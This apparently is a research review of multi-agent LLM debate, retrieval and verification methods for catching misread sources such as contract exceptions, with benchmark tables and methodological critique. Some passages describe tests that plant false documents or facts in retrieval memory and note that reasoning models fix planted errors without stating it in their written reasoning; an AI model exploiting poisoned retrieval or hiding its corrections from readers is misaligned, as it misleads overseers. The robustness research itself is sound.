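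Training also mattered more than debate. He et al. ran debates on 3,068 other claims with known verdicts. They trained the moderator on its correct rulings. Where it had ruled wrongly, another model wrote a justification for the right verdict, and the moderator was then trained to prefer that justification to its own answer. In debates that used retrieved evidence, this training raised accuracy from 53.4% to 72.0%. A single Llama model trained on the task reached 70.2%, so debate added about two percentage points.

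With no evidence, the trained moderator was right 65.0% of the time, more often than the untrained GPT-4o moderator with retrieved evidence. Some of its improvement may have come from learning which verdicts are common in the AVeriTeC dataset, and that would help less on claims from elsewhere.

Training also reduced an error that debate had made more common. Llama alone wrongly ruled that the evidence conflicted in 12.6% of the cases where another verdict was correct. As an untrained debate moderator, it did so in 26.2% of them, evidently because two debaters who always disagree can make a clear case look unclear. After training, the rate was 1.5%.

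The paper describes a few cases in which debate corrected a misreading. One claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. A single model found sources that mentioned 27 October, the day she took office, and concluded that the evidence conflicted. The debaters argued about what "confirmed" means, and the moderator correctly separated the two events. But a majority vote also got this claim right.

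In a second case, only the debate reached the right verdict. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. Lawmakers had rejected an amendment that would have added such a duty, and both the single model and the vote treated this as support for the claim. The debater arguing against the claim quoted the existing law, which already imposed the duty. These cases suggest that an opponent can draw attention to an overlooked passage, but they are selected examples, and He and colleagues didn't count how many misreadings the debate corrected or caused.

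### False and conflicting documents

Retrieval can introduce errors as well as remove them. Huang and colleagues trace these errors to searches that return the wrong documents or models that misuse the right ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) showed that false documents can be worse than none. On FaithEval, a test with subtly altered documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of questions correctly from memory but 21% with the documents in its prompt.

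MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate agent. Each agent answers using only its own document, and an aggregator combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The agents read this explanation and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. This process prevents several copies of one claim from outweighing a document that disagrees.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
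|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |

Most of the gain seems to come from reading the documents separately, not from the debate. With Llama, MADAM-RAG scored 15.8 points higher than a single prompt. It gained 10.5 of those points when the aggregator first combined the separate answers, and the other 5.3 in later rounds of debate.

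Wang and colleagues also built a harder test, RAMDocs, in which some disagreements are legitimate. For example, a system asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but leave out a false date from an altered document. An answer counts as right only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. MADAM-RAG scored 1.8 to 5.8 points higher than a single prompt, but its best score was only 34.4%. The aggregator tended to exclude more false answers but also miss slightly more valid ones.

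Wang and colleagues took questions with two valid answers, each backed by one document, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Every method became less accurate as they added more false documents. MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate, but its separate agents offer limited protection when most of the documents are wrong.

#### Showing the conflict to the agents

Some systems keep a shared memory of facts for their agents and settle contradictions before the agents see them, for example by keeping only the newest fact. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they see the contradictions. Its system, DebateGraph, stores facts from long conversations and retrieves them for three agents and a judge, all running on gpt-oss-120b.

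For each of 122 questions, the researchers planted a false fact that contradicted the stored answer. They dated it 30 days after the stored answer, so a rule that favors newer facts would select the false one. One version of the system passed on only the top-ranked fact, while the other passed on all the conflicting facts, with details such as who had supplied each one.

Showing the conflict raised the average F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The planted lie succeeded on 7 questions, down from 22.

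Resistance to lies explains only part of this gain. Showing the conflict stopped the lie on 16 questions and let it through on one. Even if all 16 had turned into perfect answers, the average would have risen by only 0.13. Much of the rest probably came from questions where the first version had discarded the true fact, leaving the agents nothing to base an answer on.

The planted conflicts may also have served as hints. Each one was about the same fact as the question, so showing it to the agents pointed them to the relevant part of a large memory. Real contradictions would often be about something else, so showing them might help less.

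The result also depended on how many facts the system could retrieve. Khan and colleagues first set a limit of 40 candidate facts, which excluded about three quarters of the planted contradictions, and the gain on affected questions was only 0.084. After discovering the problem, they raised the limit to 200 and reported both results. On a second dataset, made from Wikipedia articles, the gain was 0.111 on questions where a conflict reached the agents. Over all questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

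Both versions used the same debate, so the experiment shows what to give debaters but not whether debate was necessary. A single model given both facts might have chosen equally well. The most accurate setup gave the agents the entire conversation instead of retrieving parts of it, and used about 13 times as many tokens. If a contract is short enough to fit in the prompt, including all of it is probably also safer than retrieving parts.

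### Citations that do not support the claim

Models can misuse good sources too. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three commercial legal research tools more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. The tools retrieve from legal databases, and the companies selling them had advertised them as avoiding or nearly eliminating hallucinations. They hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without such a database.

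The study distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An answer may describe the law incorrectly, or it may be "misgrounded", meaning that it describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. *AI on Trial*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Stanford HAI, suggests that a misgrounded citation may be more harmful than an invented case. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists would miss the problem.

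Even with retrieval, the tools both invented law and misused real law. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI applied the standard from *Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Magesh and colleagues suggest a cause similar to the explanation for misread contract clauses. A general rule may appear in far more of a model's training text than the exceptions do, so the model may follow the rule even when it has retrieved an exception. The study didn't test this explanation or debate.

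The percentages are also old. The study appeared in a law journal in 2025, but LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study seems to have tested earlier versions of the products. Its distinction between wrong answers and unsupported citations is still useful, but it is weak evidence of how often current tools make either error.

### Retrieving past debates

A system can also retrieve records of its own earlier debates. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-MAD, a method for cases where most agents start with the same wrong answer. It is meant to show agents similar earlier debates and which agents turned out to be right.

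The researchers first ran debates on practice questions with known answers. For each round, every agent stored the question, the agents' answers, how far they agreed and who was right. In a new debate, an agent looks for stored cases that resemble the current situation and picks them one at a time by the highest score:

score = λ × similarity × outcome − (1 − λ) × overlap

λ = 1 − 0.9 × (share of agents that agree)

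Similarity measures how closely a stored case matches the current debate. The outcome is 1 if the agent ended the stored debate with the right answer and 0 otherwise. Overlap measures how closely a case resembles those already chosen. When three agents all disagree, λ is 0.7 and the method favours similar cases that ended with the right answer. When two of them agree, λ falls to 0.4 and the method gives more weight to variety, so the agent is more likely to read something that challenges the majority.

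R2-MAD also uses the stored cases to label another agent's current answer "high confidence" if that agent was usually right in similar situations, or "low confidence" if it was usually wrong.

The gains were largest on questions where most agents in an ordinary debate had started with a wrong answer, the cases the method was meant to help with. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these questions.

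| Subject | Ordinary debate | R2-MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Engineering | 17.4% | 27.1% |

The comparison may favour R2-MAD, because Jin and colleagues chose questions on which the ordinary debates had started badly. If R2-MAD generated its own first answers, some of its debates would have started better by luck. But the labels also changed how agents behaved on the engineering questions, where they reduced the rate at which agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one from 41.0% to 25.5%. In economics, that rate barely changed.

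Across all questions, R2-MAD scored about one to four points higher than ordinary debate, depending on the model. The retrieved cases weren't always the reason. With Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 78.0%, and it averaged 78.2% with the cases removed from the prompt and only the confidence labels kept.

The method also seems unable to help when all three agents begin with the same wrong answer. The test debates stopped once all the agents agreed, so these agents would have had no later round in which to use the memory. This may be why every form of debate scored below 10% with Qwen3-8B on the economics questions that most agents first got wrong.

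R2-MAD needs a record of how each stored debate turned out. Jin and colleagues got this from the benchmarks' answer keys, and suggest that a separate checking model or the result of running a program could provide it instead. The practice and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, so the memory may be less useful on unfamiliar tasks.

When agents summarize contracts, a lawyer could record cases in which they agreed on a summary that left out an exception. Retrieving such a case might prompt the agents to look for exceptions in a new clause, which a web search for facts would not do. Nobody has tested this. The records would also have to be reliable, since Jin and colleagues warn that a memory built from systematic mistakes could reinforce a wrong consensus.

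## Do different models or assigned positions help?

Two remedies besides retrieval are to run the agents on different models and to assign them opposing positions. Both are meant to make agents read the same text differently, creating disagreements that copies of one model would not have by themselves.

### When a weaker partner helps

Suppose two models check 100 claims and the stronger one is right about 80 of them. If a judge settles only their disagreements, adding the weaker model helps only if the judge picks the right side often enough. The table uses invented numbers.

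| Partner | Only the stronger model is right | Only the partner is right | How often the judge must pick the right side to match the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 80 claims, independent errors | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Right about 60 claims, independent errors | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Right about 60 claims, mostly shared errors | 24 | 4 | 86% |

When two debating models are equally accurate, any judge that picks the right answer more often than chance will be more accurate than either model alone. But if one model is weaker, the stronger one is usually right when they disagree, so a judge that is poor at telling which answer is right will do worse than the stronger model alone. The judge has to be even better if the models share many errors, because the weaker model is then rarely right where the stronger one is wrong.

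A weaker partner can therefore be useful if the judge can check its reasons. For example, a small model can quote the words "except as provided in Section 4.2" for the judge to check. A weaker partner is more likely to mislead if it gives only a confident answer, or if the stronger model tends to adopt its answers.

### Mixed groups in practice

*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for mixed groups, on puzzles that combine pictures with text. Some models propose solutions, and others rate them and write feedback. A coordinating model turns the feedback into questions, and the solvers try again. A statistical method then estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of the models' answers and weights them accordingly.

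The clearest comparison used 825 computer-generated puzzles.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 18.1% |
| WISE with GPT-4.1 as solver and checker | 18.2% |
| WISE with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as solver and checker | 17.5% |
| WISE with both models in both roles | 26.9% |

The procedure helped only when the models differed. However, the test puzzles have five answer options, so guessing would score about 20%, and neither model could really solve them alone. The gain may not carry over to models that are usually right.

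Combining different models also did not always improve accuracy. On 840 puzzles from children's mathematics contests, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 together scored 68.1% with WISE but 62.0% with ReConcile, the peer debate system that Zhu and colleagues also tested. GPT-4.1 alone scored 63.2% with a vote among its own repeated answers.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that mixed debates did harm. They had small models judge whether a student's answer was right, with the correct answer or a worked solution in the prompt. Three agents gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If the agents still disagreed, the majority verdict was used.

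| Agents | Debate | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.9% | 87.6% |

Both mixed groups scored above their members' average but below their best member. Laddha and colleagues attribute this shortfall to weaker agents persuading stronger ones to abandon correct verdicts. Even among copies of Qwen3-4B, when the agents disagreed at the start, the one with the correct verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases.

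The first group is a poor test of whether different training helps, since all three models belong to the Qwen series. A group of models from three companies (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) scored 86.0%, still below Qwen3-4B alone, but this group had only half the token limit. A second model also had little to add on this task, because every agent could compare the student's answer with the correct one.

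Estornell and Liu compared six copies of one model with groups made of three copies each of two models, using three pairs of models on four tests. In all 12 cases, the mixed group scored lower in ordinary debate than six copies of the better model. The scores seem to be averaged over every agent's final answer, so the weaker model's own mistakes would lower the mixed groups' scores.

WISE may have done better because it gave unreliable models less weight, whereas Laddha and colleagues counted every agent equally. But WISE assumes that the models' errors are independent. If several models share a misconception, their agreement could make them look reliable.

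### Competing, agreeing or collaborating

Chen and colleagues estimated how many errors an ideal judge of two different models could remove, and also tested how much of that reduction real debates achieve. Pairs of models looked for errors in GPT-4's responses to three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against supplied evidence and deciding whether questions have an answer. Each task had 140 responses, and about 62% of them contained an error.

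The researchers compared three forms of debate:

- **Competitive:** The debaters defend opposite verdicts before a judge.
- **Consensus-seeking:** This is the peer debate of Du and colleagues.
- **Collaborative:** Each debater defends its own answer, but must quote evidence, acknowledge the other's best point and name a possible flaw in its own argument. A judge then decides. If the two models agree at the start, there is no debate.

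The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is a version of F1 that weights catching errors more heavily than avoiding false alarms. In debates with a judge, the first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0% | 62.1% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 71.0% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
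| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3% | 60.8% | 77.2% | 79.8% |

Collaboration raised scores by two to three points when the models were similarly good. Working with Mistral Small, which scored only 62.4% alone, slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's score but still raised Llama's.

Competitive debate scored far lower than collaborative debate, partly because debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Making a debater defend a wrong position can therefore add misinterpretations to the discussion. Some of the gap arose because models held competitive debates even when they had agreed. Skipping those debates raised the scores, but they stayed below the collaborative scores for every pair of models.

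Chen and colleagues also present a mathematical argument that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two methods. But they define the risk of competitive debate by its worst stable outcome, and the risks of collaborative debate and the third method by their best, so the ranking follows partly from the definitions. They also assume that collaborators try to be informative, which a prompt can encourage but not guarantee.

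#### Did the mixed pair read better?

A more serious problem is that a higher F2 score may mean only that a system reports errors more readily. Most of the responses contained errors, so a program that marked every response as wrong would average about 89%, more than any of the debates.

The paper also gives F1 scores for a single run. Together, the two scores determine how many errors each system caught and how often its reports were right. The table shows the results for checking claims against evidence, the task closest to contract review.

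| System | Errors caught | Error reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88.2% | 66.4% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative | 83.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, collaborative | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, competitive | 62.4% | 69.7% |
| Marking every response as wrong | 100% | 62.9% |

Replacing one copy of GPT-4o-mini with Llama resembles giving the contract system a different model as its Skeptic. The mixed pair caught many more errors than the two copies, but only 62.5% of the errors it reported were real, about the same as if it had flagged claims at random. It evidently applied a stricter standard but was no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

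Competitive debate also looks less bad on this task than its F2 score implies. It missed over a third of the errors, but its reports were right more often than the other systems' reports.

An error that both models make is beyond the reach of collaborative debate as designed, because their initial agreement ends the process.

### Assigning positions to copies of one model

Koupaee and colleagues assigned positions only as a starting point, whereas competitive debaters must hold theirs to the end. They had noticed that models could find real errors in a summary when told it was unfaithful, but missed those errors when simply asked to check it.

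The MADISSE system uses four copies of one model to check a summary against its source. It assigns two copies the initial position that the summary is faithful and the other two that it is unfaithful, regardless of what each would have concluded alone. The copies debate for up to three rounds and may change position. If they still disagree, several more copies read the arguments in different orders and vote.

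The table gives balanced accuracy with Llama-3-70B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected.

| Summaries of | One agent | Debate without assigned positions | Debate with assigned positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 68.2% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| Media interviews | 56.2% | 63.1% | 66.6% |
| CNN news | 60.2% | 60.3% | 66.9% |
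| XSum news | 68.1% | 70.2% | 75.1% |

Debate with assigned positions scored 3.5 to 6.6 points higher than ordinary debate. This is some of the best evidence that copies of the same model can overcome a shared tendency to accept a fluent summary. An agent that expects an ordinary indemnity may look harder for an exception if it has to explain why the summary is wrong.

The agents caught more errors but also rejected more summaries that were accurate. Some of the gain in balanced accuracy may therefore come just from being stricter, which can raise the score of a system that had been too lenient.

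The freedom to change sides may explain why assigned positions helped here and hurt in competitive debate. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and scores, and nobody has compared temporary with permanent positions in the same system.

### Summaries with two reasonable readings

Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, one news summary refers to "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if Brexit is read as a separate topic from Trump's comments, but unfaithful if the phrase is read as saying that he commented on both.

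Koupaee and colleagues asked linguists to mark which of 770 sentences from meeting summaries were ambiguous. After two experts settled the linguists' disagreements, 131 sentences (17%) counted as ambiguous. Removing them raised balanced accuracy from 79.7% to 87.5% for debate and from 75.6% to 82.6% for a single agent. Many apparent errors therefore occurred because the answer key included only one of two defensible readings. Ambiguity was also hard to judge, since the linguists agreed only modestly before the experts stepped in.

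The debates also helped to identify ambiguous sentences. A model given a list of types of ambiguity recognised them with a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, which rose to 71.4% when it could also read the debaters' arguments. A simple rule, flagging a sentence when no agent had changed its position, scored 66.1%.

A lawyer reading an unclear contract clause might learn more from the strongest argument on each side than from a final verdict. A system that always returns one verdict would hide the ambiguity.

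### Changing what the agents read

Estornell and Liu tried to weaken a shared misconception by changing the answers that agents read between rounds. They combined three interventions:

1. *Quality pruning* keeps the half of the answers most similar in meaning to the question.
2. *Diversity pruning* then selects those that differ most from each other.
3. *Misconception refutation* asks a model to list the errors in each remaining answer and make the smallest changes that fix them. The agents then read the corrected versions.

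In one of their examples, several models connected the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all gave the same wrong answer. Voting could not have fixed this, but a model refuting the answer could point out that these are two states.

The table compares ordinary debate between six copies of a model with the interventions, on yes/no questions about a supplied passage and on arithmetic.

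| Model | Passages: ordinary debate | Passages: refutation only | Passages: all three | Arithmetic: ordinary debate | Arithmetic: refutation only | Arithmetic: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama-3 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 68% | 67% | 70% or 73% | 13% | 18% | 19% |
| Mistral | 82% | 83% | 85% | 19% | 17% | 18% |

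The paper gives two different figures for Llama-2 with all three interventions. On two other tests, one of school subjects and one of common falsehoods, combining the interventions usually raised scores by one to six points.

The refutation results are discouraging for contract review. Models were explicitly prompted to look for inconsistencies with the passage, but refutation alone changed accuracy on the passage questions by at most one point. It helped much more with arithmetic for three of the four models. A copy can often find a mistake in a sum by recalculating it, but it may well misread a passage the same way twice. Estornell and Liu prove that refutation improves debate, but they assume that each corrected answer is closer to the truth, which might not hold when the copy making the correction has the same misconception.

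Diversity pruning on its own lowered accuracy by two to seven points for every model on both of the other tests. An answer may differ from the rest because it is wrong, so seeking disagreement is risky without a way to check the answers.

### Is there evidence on misreading in particular?

None of these studies shows that using different models reduces misinterpretation. Chen and colleagues break down errors by type for one task, writing mathematics problems, but none of their categories covers misread evidence. Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 identified 28.6% of the cases of missing content when they debated collaboratively, 14.3% when each worked alone, and none when they debated competitively. Those percentages would fit two, one and zero cases out of seven.

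A chart-reading test by Cherian and colleagues had more encouraging, though tentative, results. WISE, which uses a group of different models, answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.1% for GPT-4o, 29% for Gemma 3 and 19.6% for Qwen-VL. Misreading a value on a chart is similar to misreading a contract term, but the test recorded only whether answers were right, not whether the wrong ones came from misreading. It also compared a group with single models, so the gain could come from extra checking as well as from the differences between the models.

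The evidence for assigned positions is closer to the contract problem, because every agent had the source and the test was whether the summary matched it. But invented and misread content are both labelled "unfaithful" in the main results. Sorting the errors caught only by the debate with assigned positions into these two types would show whether it corrected misreadings or mostly found more inventions.

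## Does a stronger verifier help?

A verifier checks a claim against a source, a calculation or a test instead of arguing about it. Adding one to a debate should help if the agents' main weakness is failing to notice errors. It should help much less if they notice errors but can't fix them, or if the verifier misreads the source the same way they do.

### Finding errors and repairing them

Early work on this question studied single models reviewing their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback.

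| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | After reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to end the review as soon as a model gave a right answer. This raised scores partly because models could no longer abandon right answers and partly because they got another try whenever they were wrong. Without the key, the models couldn't reliably tell which answers needed changing.

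The same researchers repeated the peer debate of Du and colleagues on all 1,319 problems in the mathematics test. Debates that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. They also found that some earlier gains from self-correction came from instructions that were in the review prompt but not in the first prompt. On a sentence-writing task, putting those instructions in the first prompt raised the initial score to 81.8%, and a review then lowered it to 75.1%. It is therefore worth telling the extracting model to include exceptions before adding a skeptic to ask about them.

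Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For most of the tasks, people marked the first wrong step, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in only 52.9% of solutions.

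The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first error was, without telling it what was wrong. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step.

Searching harder for errors also had a drawback, because models that checked every step with written reasoning more often reported errors in solutions that had none. Ji's panel showed a similar trade-off on some datasets.

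*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and similarly concluded that models could use reliable feedback but seldom produce it themselves. Correction worked when an outside tool supplied the feedback or when researchers had trained the model for the task, often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check.

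A model can check some answers one item at a time, such as a list of politicians born in New York or a list of the clause types in a contract. It can't check a summary of one long indemnity this way, because the indemnity's exceptions and conditions only make sense together.

### Have newer models changed this?

Newer models are better at correcting themselves. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the three in the table below. The logic task was to find true or false values that make a formula true, which are hard to find but easy to check. The other two columns show results on a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

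| Model | Logic formulas | Open-ended reasoning | Multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

Across all five models, a review removed about two-thirds of the errors on logic formulas and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice problems, Claude corrected 12.75% of its answers but made 13.25% wrong that had been right. Gains tended to be larger on types of problem that two other models had rated easy to verify.

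Self-correction can therefore work without outside feedback, but its success still depends on how easily a model can check the answer. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a vote that used the same amount of compute, and none of their tasks involved summarising documents. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that extra rounds of correction helped reasoning models only marginally, probably because these models already check their work before answering.

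Newer results also suggest that a model can correct an answer without first recognising that it is wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested a Claude model on 148 wrong answers it had given to mathematics problems. Claude recognised only 10.1% of them as wrong, yet it corrected 29.1% when asked to try again without a hint. When told where the error was, it corrected just 12.8%. The test included only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right ones a fresh attempt would spoil.

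A model may also correct an error without saying so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning about mathematics problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in their written reasoning. They corrected it openly in less than 6%. If such a model shared its reasoning in a debate, the other agents would read the uncorrected error.

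*RiddleBench* (2025) is more relevant to the question of shared priors. The model QwQ 32B correctly judged another model's flawed reasoning to be flawed 44.1% of the time, but its own only 17.3% of the time. Its own errors came from puzzles it couldn't solve, so they were probably harder for it to judge than the other model's. This weakens the result as an argument for using a different model as the skeptic.

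### What a verifier can settle

| Verifier | What it can establish | Would it catch a dropped exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Whether a quotation or figure appears in the source | No, if the quoted words are accurate |
| Calculator | Whether a result follows from the numbers entered | No |
| Program tests | Whether code gives the expected results in the cases tested | No, because a clause in ordinary language can't be run |
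| Model that compares meaning | Whether the source seems to support the claim | Yes, if the model reads both correctly |

The first three are reliable because they don't interpret anything, but this also limits what they can catch. Text matching can expose some misreadings, such as a summary that gives a notice period of 60 days when the only period in the contract is 90 days. A program could also flag any clause that contains "except", "unless" or "subject to" when the summary has no similar words, but someone would still have to decide whether the missing words mattered.

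Only the fourth kind of verifier, which interprets text, can judge whether a paraphrase of an indemnity is accurate, and it may make the same mistake as the model it checks. The Verifier in the contract experiment also interpreted text, but only to confirm that a clause was present.

### CLAIR-Fin

*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank, which often presents the same information in text, tables and charts. The system combines a calculator, a debate and two checks by a model that compares meaning.

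The system first splits a question into up to eight claims. For example, if the question asks how far inflation fell and why, the claims would include at least one about a number and one about a cause. Separate agents then search the text, tables and charts for evidence, and a calculator computes changes between figures in a table.

Next, the system decides which claims need a debate. Each kind of evidence has a weight that depends on the type of claim:

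| Claim about | Table | Calculation | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A trend | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A cause | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The system adds up the weights of the kinds of evidence it finds for a claim and sends the claim to debate if the total is below 0.75. A number found only in a table scores 0.55, so it goes to debate. A number that also has a supporting calculation scores 0.85, and a cause mentioned in a single passage scores exactly 0.75, so both skip debate.

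In the debate, one agent drafts the claim. A model checks whether the evidence supports the draft, and the system allows one repair if it doesn't. A second agent then looks for six kinds of flaw, including wrong numbers, wrong fiscal years, overstated scope and overstated causes. If it finds a serious flaw, the claim goes back for another draft, up to twice.

Every claim then has to pass a final check, whether or not the agents debated it. The system writes a sentence from the evidence, and the same model judges whether the evidence supports that sentence. If it doesn't, the system marks the claim as having insufficient evidence. The system abstains from the whole question only if every claim fails.

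#### Would this system reach misreadings?

The system decides whether to start a debate by counting the kinds of evidence it has, not by checking whether an agent read them correctly. A similar rule for contracts would send an invented liability cap to debate if the search found nothing to support it, but a misread indemnity would probably skip the debate because a real clause seems to support it. Faria and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: overstated causes are the flaw least likely to reach the opposing agent.

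The final gate could still catch the misread indemnity, but the same model performs both checks on meaning. If it consistently overlooks a certain kind of exception, the second check won't help.

The calculator has a similar limitation, because it depends on a model to read the tables. The system reads each table up to three times and uses it only if two readings largely agree. Faria and colleagues point out that agreement shows a reading is repeatable but doesn't show it is correct.

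#### What each part contributed

Faria and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions, removing one part at a time. A separate model scored faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved evidence supported the answer.

| Version | Faithfulness | Fully correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.889 | 59.2% | 5.4% |
| Without weights by type of claim | 0.883 | 58.5% | 6.0% |
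| Without the check on drafts | 0.857 | 54.8% | 7.8% |
| Without the final gate | 0.845 | 56.1% | 6.5% |
| Without debate | 0.770 | 52.4% | 10.4% |

Removing debate hurt performance most. It also nearly doubled abstentions, from 27 questions to 52, presumably because claims that failed the final gate had no chance to be redrafted. Of the answers the system gave, 62.6% were fully correct with debate and 58.5% without it, so debate seems to have improved the answers as well as increased their number. But the study didn't test whether one agent redrafting its own claims would have done as well.

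The final gate also helped, though the small differences in the table may be partly chance. Removing the gate apparently increased abstentions, which should not happen because a gate can only reject claims.

The advantage over simpler systems was also modest. Basic retrieval with a single answer scored 0.780 for faithfulness, but a version with a better search method (HyDE) scored 0.874.

Abstaining on 27 questions is a fairly small loss if most of those answers would have been wrong, but the published results don't show how many would have been. Two banking experts rated the system's decisions about when to abstain at roughly 4 out of 5. The checks let through 59 wrong answers and 118 that were only partly correct, far more flawed answers than they withheld.

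In a later check, only 78.3% of published claims were supported by their citations, although the final gate should have blocked unsupported claims. The final rewriting may have changed some claims, or the two checks may have given different results. The system also gave each claim a risk score, but the scores had almost no correlation with whether answers were correct (−0.072). The main results don't separate fabrications from misinterpretations, so they don't show which kind of error the checks removed.

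### When a scoring model misreads a debate

Scoring models also have to compare meaning, and they can misread a debate. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding for this reason.

In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an adviser planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In one setup the agents worked separately, and in the other they read each other's messages. A scoring model flagged any statement that contradicted one of six facts about the trip. It flagged far more statements when the agents shared messages, apparently because the wrong destination had spread.

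But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has noticed the error rather than adopted it. Rodrigues had three models from different companies rescore the saved messages, separating errors that an agent asserted from errors it only reported. The table gives the share of all fact checks, with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Scoring | Agents working separately | Agents sharing messages |
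|---|---|---|
| Original: any contradiction | 28.9% | 55.4% |
| New: error asserted by the agent | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| New: error only reported as another source's claim | 14.8% | 36.9% |

When agents shared messages, the original scoring model flagged 266 of 480 fact checks. Under the new scoring, agents asserted an error in only 50 of the 480. In their 50 messages, the planner and adviser reported the wrong destination as someone else's claim 49 times and never asserted it themselves.

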